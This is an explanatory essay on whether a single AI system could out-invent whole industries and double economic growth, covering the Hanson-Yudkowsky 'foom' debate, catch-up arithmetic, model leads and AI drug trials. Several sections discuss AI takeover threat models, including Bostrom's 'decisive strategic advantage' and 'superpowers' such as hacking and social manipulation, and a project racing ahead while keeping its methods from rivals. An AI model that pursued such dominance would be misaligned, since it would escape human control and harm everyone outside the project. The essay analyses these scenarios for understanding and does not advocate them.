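# Could an AI Out-Invent Specialised Industries and Double Economic Growth?

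## What is being claimed, and how would it be measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps people write software, look for new medicines and design computer chips. Two claims about where this could lead have become prominent. The first is that a single AI system could be better at developing technologies than the industries that specialise in them, and perhaps better than the rest of the world combined. The second is that AI will at least double growth rates across most of the economy.

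The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known version of the first claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described one project whose AI system takes over the work of improving itself and then matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, could not see how one project would innovate so much faster than everyone else. He had already argued about this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

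On the second claim, the consultancy Accenture analysed 12 developed economies and concluded that AI could double their annual growth rates by 2035. This is an estimate of potential from a firm that sells advice on technology, so it deserves some caution. Some people in the AI business suggest much higher growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Elon Musk's endorsement of a post about "economic doublings".

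### Why either claim could hold alone

If one firm owned an AI system that designed better medicines, batteries and chips than the industries that make them, the economy could still grow at 2 percent a year. Clinical trials and new factories take years, and the firm may keep some inventions for its own use. Its best inventions may also be in sectors too small to affect total growth much. The economist Tim Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, gives the example of farming, which has become so productive, and takes so small a share of spending, that doubling its productivity again would hardly show in the national figures.

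Suppose instead that thousands of firms rent AI from half a dozen competing suppliers. A hospital group schedules its operating theatres better, a builder wastes less concrete, and a small drug company tests twice as many compounds. Growth rises from 2 to 4 percent because nearly everyone improves faster than before, and nobody dominates invention. This is compatible with Hanson's position, since he accepts that smarter machines may greatly raise overall growth and doubts only that one of them would leave the rest behind. Harford notes that China, Japan and South Korea all had long stretches of growth at around 7 percent a year. They are a loose precedent, because they were catching up with richer countries, largely by adopting technology that already existed.

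The two claims are connected in one way, through copying. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what one country would need to out-produce all others combined. He tentatively concludes that it would have to start with more than half of world output, if the others kept trading among themselves, and then stop them from copying its technology. Preventing copying means refusing sales, which makes the leader poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to manage this than a country, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". An AI developer with a long lead in invention would face a similar choice. It could sell its inventions widely, which would spread growth but let rivals learn from them, or keep them to itself, which would protect its lead but benefit the wider economy less.

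### Four grades of the first claim

"Better than the specialists" can mean very different things, depending on which specialists. Every version compares them with a single AI system, including all its running copies, controlled by one developer or by itself.

In the weakest version of the claim, an AI system out-invents one specialist team, such as a university group that designs proteins. In a stronger version, it out-invents a whole specialised industry, meaning the firms, laboratories, suppliers and regulators that together develop one kind of technology. This is much harder. A system that picks promising molecules better than the best chemists has beaten a team, but the drug industry also makes the molecule, tests it on patients, wins approval and produces it by the tonne. In a third version, the system out-invents all industries at once, each in its own field.

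The strongest version of the claim is Hanson's reading of Bostrom, in which one small team with its AI becomes vastly better than the entire rest of the world put together. This adds universities, government laboratories and every rival AI system to the comparison, and lets them all pool what they know. In a passage on Luke Muehlhauser's website, Hanson specifies that the rest of the world, including its other AIs, is also working to innovate and to protect itself from theft.

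Hanson's benchmark therefore changes over time, whereas Bostrom's "civilization baseline" is fixed at humanity's present capability. A system could pass Bostrom's baseline in some future year and still be less capable than the rest of the world, which would have better tools by then. Hanson's benchmark is the right one for a claim about out-inventing everyone else.

A discovery is credited to the single system only if that system or its developer directs the work. If a drug company rents a copy of an AI model, and the company's own scientists choose the disease, direct the work and run the trials, then the industry has made the discovery with a new tool. Without this rule, any model that became popular enough would count as beating every industry that used it, and the first claim would come true by definition.

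The fair measure of an AI that out-invents an industry is the products in use, and how good, cheap and quick to arrive they are. Papers and patents are easy to count, but they come early in the process. Someone with an idea has to build a prototype, test it and, in many fields, persuade a regulator. A manufacturer then has to make the product cheaply, and buyers have to change how they work. That last step can matter as much as the first. When factories replaced steam-driven belts with electric motors, they saved energy at once. The motors also let them abandon the old centralised layout, which raised productivity further.

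### The size of world research

At the top grade, AI would have to out-invent a very large research effort. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world may have spent 3.8 trillion dollars on research and development (R&D) in 2024. The United States and China each spent about 1 trillion and the European Union 0.6 trillion. According to Our World in Data, such totals cover running costs, buildings and equipment, regardless of who provides the money.

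The figure for R&D spending depends on how currencies are converted and which year's prices are used. The OECD converts by purchasing power, or what money buys in each country; at market exchange rates, China's R&D spending is only about half of America's. WIPO's *End of Year Edition* (2025), from the UN agency for intellectual property, gives 2.87 trillion dollars for the same year, but in 2015 prices. It puts R&D at about 2 percent of world output.

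Measured in people, the benchmark is the world's roughly 12 million researchers. This figure multiplies the 2023 rate of 1,486 researchers per million inhabitants, from the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), by a population of about 8.1 billion. Researchers are counted in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one (Our World in Data). The figure excludes technicians and support staff, whom the OECD (2026) groups with researchers as "R&D personnel". The blog Planned Obsolescence cites an estimate of about 20 million full-time equivalents in R&D worldwide.

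Dividing the OECD's spending figure by the 12 million researchers gives a little over $300,000 a year for each. Much of that goes to assistants, instruments, materials and buildings rather than to the researcher's pay. A single system that matched the thinking of all 12 million would still need access to most of those things.

Planned Obsolescence's best guess is that sufficiently powerful AI would increase the world's innovative effort more than a hundredfold, because the chips needed to train such a system could then run it on billions of tasks in parallel. The guess assumes a hypothetical model several generations past GPT-4, and Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that work in the physical world could limit the effect considerably. It also doesn't specify who would direct the billions of copies, which could all work for one developer or for every company on earth.

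The industries that an AI would have to out-invent are growing too. The number of researchers rose by 4.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2023, a pace that doubles it in about 16 years. Some of the most relevant companies are expanding far faster. OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) reports that the chip designer Nvidia raised its R&D spending by 43 percent in 2025. If an AI system needs three years to overtake today's chip designers, the industry may be much larger by then.

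### Output, growth and productivity

The second claim is that an AI could double the rate of economic growth, which is the yearly percentage rise in output after adjusting for inflation, either in total or per person. Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP).

Output can rise because people work more hours, because firms install more machines and buildings, or because the same labour and capital yield more. Economists calculate the last part as a remainder and call it total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year when hours worked grow by 1 percent and the stock of capital by 3 percent. Economists weight each input's growth by its share of income, roughly two thirds for labour and one third for capital. Labour then accounts for about 0.7 points and capital for 1 point,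 which leaves 1.3 points for TFP.

People often use TFP as a gauge of technology, though it is a rough one because it also includes whatever statisticians fail to measure. Separating TFP from capital is still useful for judging AI, because a boom in building data centres can raise growth for some years just by adding capital, whether or not anyone has become better at producing anything.

Doubling economic growth would mean raising it from about 2 to 4 percent a year per person in rich countries, or from about 3 to 6 percent a year for total world output. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). Planned Obsolescence puts growth in total world output at about 3 percent a year over recent decades, compared with about 1 percent around 1800.

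These small numbers compound. At a growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 35 years at 2 percent and about 18 at 4 percent. Over ten years, 4 percent growth raises output by 48 percent and 2 percent growth raises it by 22 percent, so the faster economy ends up about 21 percent larger (1.48 / 1.22 ≈ 1.21). That is a large gain, but far less than the doubling of output that people sometimes take doubled growth to mean.

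AI could also fall well short of doubling growth and still make the economy much larger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares US growth of 2.5 percent a year with growth of 3.5 percent. By 2050, GDP would be $54.7 trillion at the faster rate, 25 percent more than the $43.7 trillion at the slower rate.

### A higher level or a higher rate

Most new technologies make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain the difference with three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it, by improving visibility and reducing accidents. Once everyone had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old trend. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept improving and prompted further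 inventions, such as new factory layouts. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, and such an invention can raise growth for as long as the research keeps producing useful results.

Baily and colleagues find signs of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They expect it to raise the level of productivity but leave open how quickly.

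A large one-off gain in output can look like a doubling of the growth rate while it is taking place. The table compares three economies that start with an output of 100. The first grows at 2 percent a year throughout. The second has the same trend, plus a one-off gain of about 21 percent spread evenly over the first ten years. The third grows at 4 percent a year throughout.

| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
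|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent throughout | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| One-off gain in the first ten years, then 2 percent | 148 | 180 | 220 |
| 4 percent throughout | 148 | 219 | 324 |

The second and third economies are identical for ten years, so even perfect output statistics could not tell them apart during that time. The gap opens later, and by year 30 the third economy is nearly 50% larger than the second. To tell them apart sooner, one would have to measure whether adoption is nearing its limit and whether research is producing useful products at a faster pace.

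### What "across the board" would take

National growth can double even if growth stays the same in most of the economy. If nine tenths of an economy keeps growing at 2 percent and the remaining tenth speeds up from 2 to 22 percent, total growth rises to 4 percent. A surge in AI companies and their suppliers could in principle cause this alone. A broad doubling therefore requires, first, that growth at least doubles in most sectors and that those sectors together make up more than half of output.

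Growth must also double in most large economies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (White House, 2026) notes that the Industrial Revolution sped up growth in the industrialising nations and left the others behind, and AI could do the same. A reasonable bar is a doubling in six of the ten largest economies, each measured against its own recent trend, because 4 percent growth would be a doubling for the United States but a slump for India.

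The test also has to cover several years, because growth in a single year may be a rebound. World manufacturing grew by 8.9 percent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, then by 2.0 percent in 2022, according to the UN Statistics Division. Requiring five years at double the average of the previous decade would rule out most such rebounds. The five-year threshold is a judgement, like the choice of six economies, and the table shows its limit, since a one-off gain spread over ten years would pass. Five such years would establish that growth had doubled broadly for a time, but it would take a second decade of data to show whether the doubling lasted.

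## Could one AI system out-invent everyone else?

The best-known argument over this question took place in late 2008, in a series of blog posts by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

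Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that intelligent machines could greatly speed up growth, but he expected one system to race ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the firms around them to improve together, each using what the others learned.

### One mind or many contributors

Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that a single AI would become far smarter than anything around it within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and would soon deliver technology that people would need decades to develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scored both men's predictions some 15 years later, quotes this as his own summary of his position.

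His example was molecular nanotechnology, tiny factories that build products out of individual atoms. Whether an AI could develop this quickly depends on how hard it is to build as well as on how clever the AI is. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises the views of Epoch researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho. They argue that such predictions often rest only on AI models becoming more capable, without serious analysis of the engineering.

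Yudkowsky expected a break with the past because people have never been able to redesign their own brains, even though writing and science made further discoveries easier. An AI that could rewrite its own program would become better at inventing, and each improvement could help it find the next.

Hanson thought this put too much weight on the design of a mind and too little on what it knows. In his view, people are powerful today because they have been accumulating tools, skills and knowledge for a very long time. He argued that if someone gave a group of humans better brains and left them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them. He also thought that large insights were rare and that most progress came from many small ones, which no single group could supply.

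The evidence is mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models such as GPT-4 are much more general, and their developers trained them on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

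Hanson was right on this point, but it weakens his wider argument because the accumulated knowledge turned out to be easy to absorb. One system can now take in much of what every specialised industry has published. But it can't learn from publications what industries never wrote down or chose to keep secret, such as how to run a particular factory or which experiments failed.

### The UberTool company

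Hanson tested Yudkowsky's idea with an imaginary company called UberTool. He began by noting that toolmakers use tools themselves. For example, better chips help engineers write better design software, which helps them make better chips. When such loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly for a while.

UberTool has picked a promising set of tools and wants to spend millions on developing them in such a burst. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it plans to expand and "take over the world". Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, given that such bursts usually run out quickly. If nothing could, he saw no reason to find the same plan more credible when an AI carried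 it out.

He suggested that the closest thing to a real UberTool was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. He then led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people had heard of them.

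Engelbart had a head start and understood what the most powerful invention of his century was good for. Yet his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have changed much. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights to become effective, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

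### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to outpace the rest of the world, but he thought the reasons would not apply to an AI.

One reason was that Engelbart's tools left most of the thinking untouched. The mouse, for example, did not help writers find good arguments and sentences, which is the hard part of writing. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, a word processor that he expected to raise productivity by 20 percent would raise it by only 2 percent.

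The gains also shrink with each round. Yudkowsky imagined a team whose tools make it 50 percent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 percent and then another of 1 percent. Together these come to about 67 percent (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67), which is good for a company but far too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

Finally, a small team gets most of its progress from other people. If a firm creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, then becoming 50 percent better at its own work speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 percent. Engelbart bought his hardware and electricity from outside suppliers and could not make those suppliers improve any faster.

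An AI might escape all these limits if it could do the thinking itself and take over more and more of the work that outsiders now do. Yudkowsky joked that things would have been different if every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by one point.

Hanson did not accept that changes to a mind were so special. He pointed out that many important innovations had widened the range of things people could deliberately improve, yet growth rates had very rarely changed. He also doubted that modern computer tools had made office workers only 10 percent more productive, the figure Yudkowsky had used. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant part of the gain was what went into making still better tools, and he thought that part was small.

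How much of the work an AI system can do without outside help depends on the field. It can write a new version of a computer program and test it immediately, but a medicine it designs still has to be tested in patients.

### What makes a lead grow or shrink

During the debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads tend to be large when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins make further wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be small when firms need each other's products, share technical standards and can see enough of each other's work to copy it. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

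Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this was where AI would differ.

Yudkowsky also expected innovations to spread less between AIs than they do between companies. Researchers in 2008 were building AI systems in many incompatible ways, so he thought an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as those of most technologies do. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson clearly right, because most developers now use one basic design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with text, speech and images alike. Some readers who commented on the essay disagree, pointing out that two language models can't simply exchange what they have learned and that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Both sides are partly right,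 because methods have spread easily between developers, but the knowledge inside a trained model is much harder to transfer without copying the whole model.

The essay also supports Hanson's view on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that, with the right program, a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human one. Progress since 2012 has instead needed enormous amounts of hardware. AI developers therefore depend on chipmakers and power companies that also supply their rivals, and a secret project in a basement is less likely. But the need for hardware also limits the race to a few very rich competitors, and Hanson himself lists unequal resources as a cause of larger leads.

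In a more recent restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson notes that a runaway AI venture would have to prevent others from using its key innovation while it grew. The essay replies that a superintelligent AI could build its own highly productive economy from scratch. One commenter objects that the AI would have this ability only after pulling ahead, so its superintelligence can't explain how its early growth escaped control. The same objection applies to copying, because early on a system only slightly better than its rivals would have to keep its methods from them.

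### Why specialists trade

Hanson argued in 1999 that futurists imagine groups far more self-sufficient than any real group. Progress in each part of the world depends on progress in all the others, and trade spreads the gains.

Trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything. Suppose a week of an AI system's computing power yields either ten chip designs or two plans for drug trials, while a specialist firm can produce one chip design or one trial plan in a week. The system is better at both tasks, but it gives up five chip designs for each trial plan it makes, while the firm gives up only one. If the system trades the firm three chip designs for a plan, it ends up with two more designs than if it had made the plan itself, and the firm gets three designs for a week's work that could have produced only one. Economists say the firm has a comparative advantage in trial plans.

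Comparative advantage explains why a very capable system might still buy from specialists, but it does not guarantee them a large share of the inventing. In this example the system is still the better inventor in both fields, so the first claim could be true even with extensive trade. The specialists could also lose the business if the system's computing power became so cheap that explaining a task to an outsider cost more than doing it.

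Some of the reasons for human specialisation don't apply to AI. A chemist trains for years, can master only a few fields in a lifetime, and can't be copied. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, each with the same training in chemistry, law and engineering. The copies can work day and night, possibly much faster than people.

Copies of the AI could also share what they learn. If the developer stored every copy's results in a common record, or trained the next version on them, a lesson from a battery project could reach a copy working on medicines within hours. A human company might not learn the same lesson from another company until it read a patent, attended a conference or hired one of the other's employees.

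However, these advantages mostly concern thinking. An AI with a chemist's skills still needs a laboratory, and a factory built to make chips can't switch to vaccines just because its operator understands both. Copies with the same training may also share blind spots. If a million copies wrongly dismiss an approach, none will try it, whereas in a scattered human industry someone stubborn often does. Hanson adds that a very large system would have to solve enormous coordination problems of its own.

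### Bostrom's superpower and Drexler's services

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists technology research among six "superpowers" that a very advanced AI might have, along with others such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. An AI with this superpower would excel at designing advanced technologies and planning how to develop them. Bostrom treated it as one route to a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead large enough to let a project dominate the world completely.

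Gaining a decisive advantage requires much more than out-inventing everyone else. A company could be the best inventor in every field and still depend on its government for protection, on courts to enforce its patents and on rivals for its raw materials. It would also have to turn its inventions into power before others could copy them or stop it.

Bostrom therefore compared the length of a project's lead with the time an AI would need to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the AI needed only hours or days, a project with a lead of even a few weeks could be the only one to have such an advanced system. If it needed decades, several projects would probably advance together. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible. The United States' lead in building the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949. A lead that long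 would be more than enough for an AI that needed only months to go far beyond human ability.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would complete a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a proof. Because developing AI is itself a collection of such tasks, specialised services could automate it and drive very fast progress without any one system improving itself.

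Developers have since built broader models than Drexler's picture might suggest, but they sell them to many firms as services for particular jobs. His argument also leaves open who owns the services. If one company owned a thousand specialised AIs, directed their work and kept the results, outsiders would face much the same rival as if it ran one general system. Drexler's alternative spreads invention across the economy only if many organisations control the services or can buy them.

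### How long would it take to catch up?

To see what one project would need to match everyone else, suppose it starts with 0.1 percent of the world's inventive capacity. By the totals given earlier, that is about 12,000 of the world's 12 million researchers, or $3.8 billion of its yearly research spending. The rest of the world has 999 times as much capacity, which grows by 4 percent a year.

If the project doubles its capacity every year, the ratio of its capacity to the others' grows by a factor of 2 / 1.04 a year. It catches up after ln 999 / (ln 2 − ln 1.04) ≈ 10.6 years. If it doubles every month, its capacity grows by a factor of 4,096 a year, and it catches up in about 10 months.

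The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. A project that began with 1 percent of the world's capacity, rather than 0.1 percent, would still need about 7 years to match everyone else if its capacity doubled every year.

The result depends far more on what the others do. If the rest of the world also speeds up to 50 percent growth a year, the project that doubles yearly needs 24 years to catch up. If the others double every year as well, the project never catches up.

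Copying is one way the others might speed up. The table assumes that some share of the project's growth advantage leaks to everyone else and raises their growth rate.

| Share of the growth advantage that leaks | Project doubles every year | Project doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 years | 10 months |
| Half | 21 years | 20 months |
| Nine tenths | 106 years | 8.3 years |

Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about the difference in growth rates and the amount of leakage. Hanson expects a small difference and a lot of leakage, while Yudkowsky expects a large difference and little leakage.

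The calculation favours the project by assuming that its capacity keeps doubling. In both cases without leakage, that capacity has to grow more than a thousandfold. If research capacity cost what it does today, the project that doubles monthly would, within ten months, have to spend money as fast as the whole world now spends it on research. No company could pay for that, so almost all of the growth would have to come from better software or from the system finding much cheaper ways to do research.

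### How long do leads last now?

The record so far can show how quickly rivals have caught up, but it can't directly test Yudkowsky's prediction, because that prediction is about systems that improve themselves.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year after its release in March 2023. When Epoch published the finding in July 2026, the second-longest lead was OpenAI o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

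Those figures exaggerate how often one developer overtook another, because a company that replaces its own best model also counts as a change. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and its successor GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later. Some leads are also too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, but the margins of error on both its score and GPT-5.5 Pro's were about eleven points wide. Even so, GPT-4's long lead did not become permanent, as it might have if being ahead were enough to get further ahead.

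Another measure of leakage is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, little changed from its earlier estimate of three months. The gap varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

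The true gap between open and closed models may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an essay comparing public tests with private ones, concludes that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its questions by accident. The essay also warns that some outside companies may run the open models badly in private tests, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

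Leads between countries have lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

This evidence fits Hanson's expectation of heavy leakage well. However, the measurements cover only released models, and a developer may use a better one internally for months before selling it. They also measure answers to test questions rather than capacity to invent, which would be far lower for a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips.

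### Why a short lead could still be enough

How far behind a four-month lag leaves a follower depends on how fast the leader is improving. The table shows how many times greater the leader's research capacity would be at any moment if the follower always reached the leader's level after a fixed delay.

| Leader's capacity doubles every | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
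| Four months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| Month | 16 times | 128 times |

A delay that keeps the race close today could put one system ahead of most of its rivals combined if doubling became faster. At yearly doubling, two followers who pooled their work would out-invent the leader even if both were seven months behind. At monthly doubling, it would take 16 followers, each four months behind, to match the leader.

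Yudkowsky made a similar point with a more extreme case, a race to build computer copies of human minds that run 10,000 times faster than people. A team that improved its copies 50 minutes before anyone else would gain almost a year of extra research. He did not believe in this scenario and used it only to explain why such races become unstable. Today a laboratory that makes a battery 50 percent better has to build a factory before it benefits much from the discovery, which gives rivals time to respond. A project that could make everything it needed itself would face a shorter delay.

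The lag might not stay fixed either. Rivals now learn from published research, from staff who change employers and from the leading models, whose answers they can use to train their own. A developer could cut off rivals' access to those answers by no longer selling its best system. It would do so only if the system was worth more as an in-house researcher than as a product, which depends on how much AI can speed up its own development.

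## How much faster can AI make drug and materials development?

An AI developer that kept its best system for its own research would still have to test most of its inventions in the physical world. Medicines are probably the hardest case. A chemist can see within days whether a molecule sticks to a protein in a test tube, but finding out whether it helps sick people takes years. Materials don't need to be tested on patients, but someone still has to make them, measure their properties and learn to produce them by the tonne.

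### From target to approval

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that changes what the target does, adjust it until it is potent and safe enough, and test it in cells and animals. These preclinical steps typically take four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

Trials in people have three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

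| Stage | Time | Cost per candidate | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to end of animal tests | 4 to 5 years | $18.5 million | 35 percent |
| Phase I | Several months | $15 million | 52 percent |
| Phase II | Several months to 2 years | $40 million | 29 percent |
| Phase III | 1 to 4 years | $150 million | 58 percent |
| Review | About 1 year | $40 million | 91 percent |

The trial lengths are FDA figures taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The cost estimates and the preclinical success rate come from Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, who published them in 2010, so today's costs are higher. The other success rates are from the trade group BIO and cover 2011 to 2020.

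Multiplying the last four success rates gives 7.9 percent as the share of drugs entering Phase I that win approval, and the review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives the same figure. The FDA's rates for the three phases are 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent, which give a similar overall rate but with more of the failures in Phase III.

The clinical stage takes a median of 8.3 years, longer than the trials themselves because it also includes time spent planning, recruiting patients, raising money and analysing results. Estimates of the cost of one approved drug, including failures, range from about $879 million to $2.6 billion. Cancer drugs are even harder to develop. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the trials alone, with less than a 5 percent chance of passing all three phases.

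### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same is true of any process whose steps follow one another. Let p be the share of the time that AI can shorten and s the factor by which it does so. The process then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old time, which gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

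If AI makes a third of the process ten times as fast, the whole process goes 1.43 times as fast. If that third took no time, the whole process would still go only 1.5 times as fast.

The preclinical steps take roughly 4.5 of the 12.8 years of drug development. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, needed about 18 months to find a target and design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Saving three years this way would make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

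Rentosertib has gone through its trials no faster than an ordinary drug. It entered Phase I in 2021. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III patient in September 2026, and the doctor leading the trial expects approval to take another three to four years under favourable conditions. Approval would then come around 2030, roughly nine years after the first trial began.

AI might also shorten the clinical stage by finding suitable patients, preparing applications and analysing results. Suppose patients have to spend four of the 12.8 years taking the drug and being monitored, while AI makes everything else ten times as fast. Development would then take about 4.9 years, a speed-up of 2.6. This is much better than 1.5, but hospitals, regulators and investors would have to move ten times as fast too.

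### More successes from the same trials

Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many projects succeed. If 16 of every 100 candidates reached the market instead of 8, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs, even with trials as long as they are now.

The table uses the BIO rates to show what happens to 100 candidates that enter Phase I when one or two of the rates improve.

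| Change | Enter Phase III | Win approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 7.9 |
| Phase I success rises to 85 percent | 25 | 12.9 |
| Phase II success rises to 40 percent | 21 | 10.9 |
| Both of these | 34 | 17.8 |
| Only Phase III success rises, to 80 percent | 15 | 10.9 |

The 85 and 40 percent rates are close to what AI-designed drugs have achieved so far. If they held for every drug and the later stages stayed the same, approvals would more than double, but the industry would also have to run more than twice as many Phase III trials, which are the most expensive. A higher success rate in Phase III would increase approvals without requiring more of these trials, but no AI-designed drug has a long enough record at that stage to show whether AI helps.

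The extra drugs would also arrive late. A better candidate that enters Phase I in 2026 would typically reach patients in about 2034.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The most widely cited success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 21 out of 24 AI-designed molecules had passed Phase I, a rate of 80 to 90 percent. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded, but with so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

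The 2024 analysis described the 40 percent figure as similar to the historical average, but the data firm PitchBook considers it an improvement over the current industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports 45 percent for the AI companies, also based on limited data.

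The advantage in Phase I is better supported, though it may be shrinking. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials and sells health data, found that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at smaller drug companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years. Across the industry, success rates held steady and development times rose to match their longest of the past decade.

AI would plausibly help more in Phase I than in Phase II because of what each phase tests. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so a well-designed molecule will still fail if it is aimed at the wrong target.

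Some of the Phase I advantage may also come from choosing easier problems. The chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues note that most AI-designed drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research showing that AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms whose own experts can filter out false leads.

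Rentosertib is an exception because nobody had previously linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis. Its phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients and the margins of error overlapped, so the result is encouraging but far from proof that the drug works.

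The Phase III trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers*. Insilico's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, acknowledges that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate overall and says too few have completed late-stage trials.

Several others have already failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Exscientia and its partner stopped developing DSP-1181 after Phase I even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often stop for business reasons, so this does not necessarily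 mean the molecule was bad.

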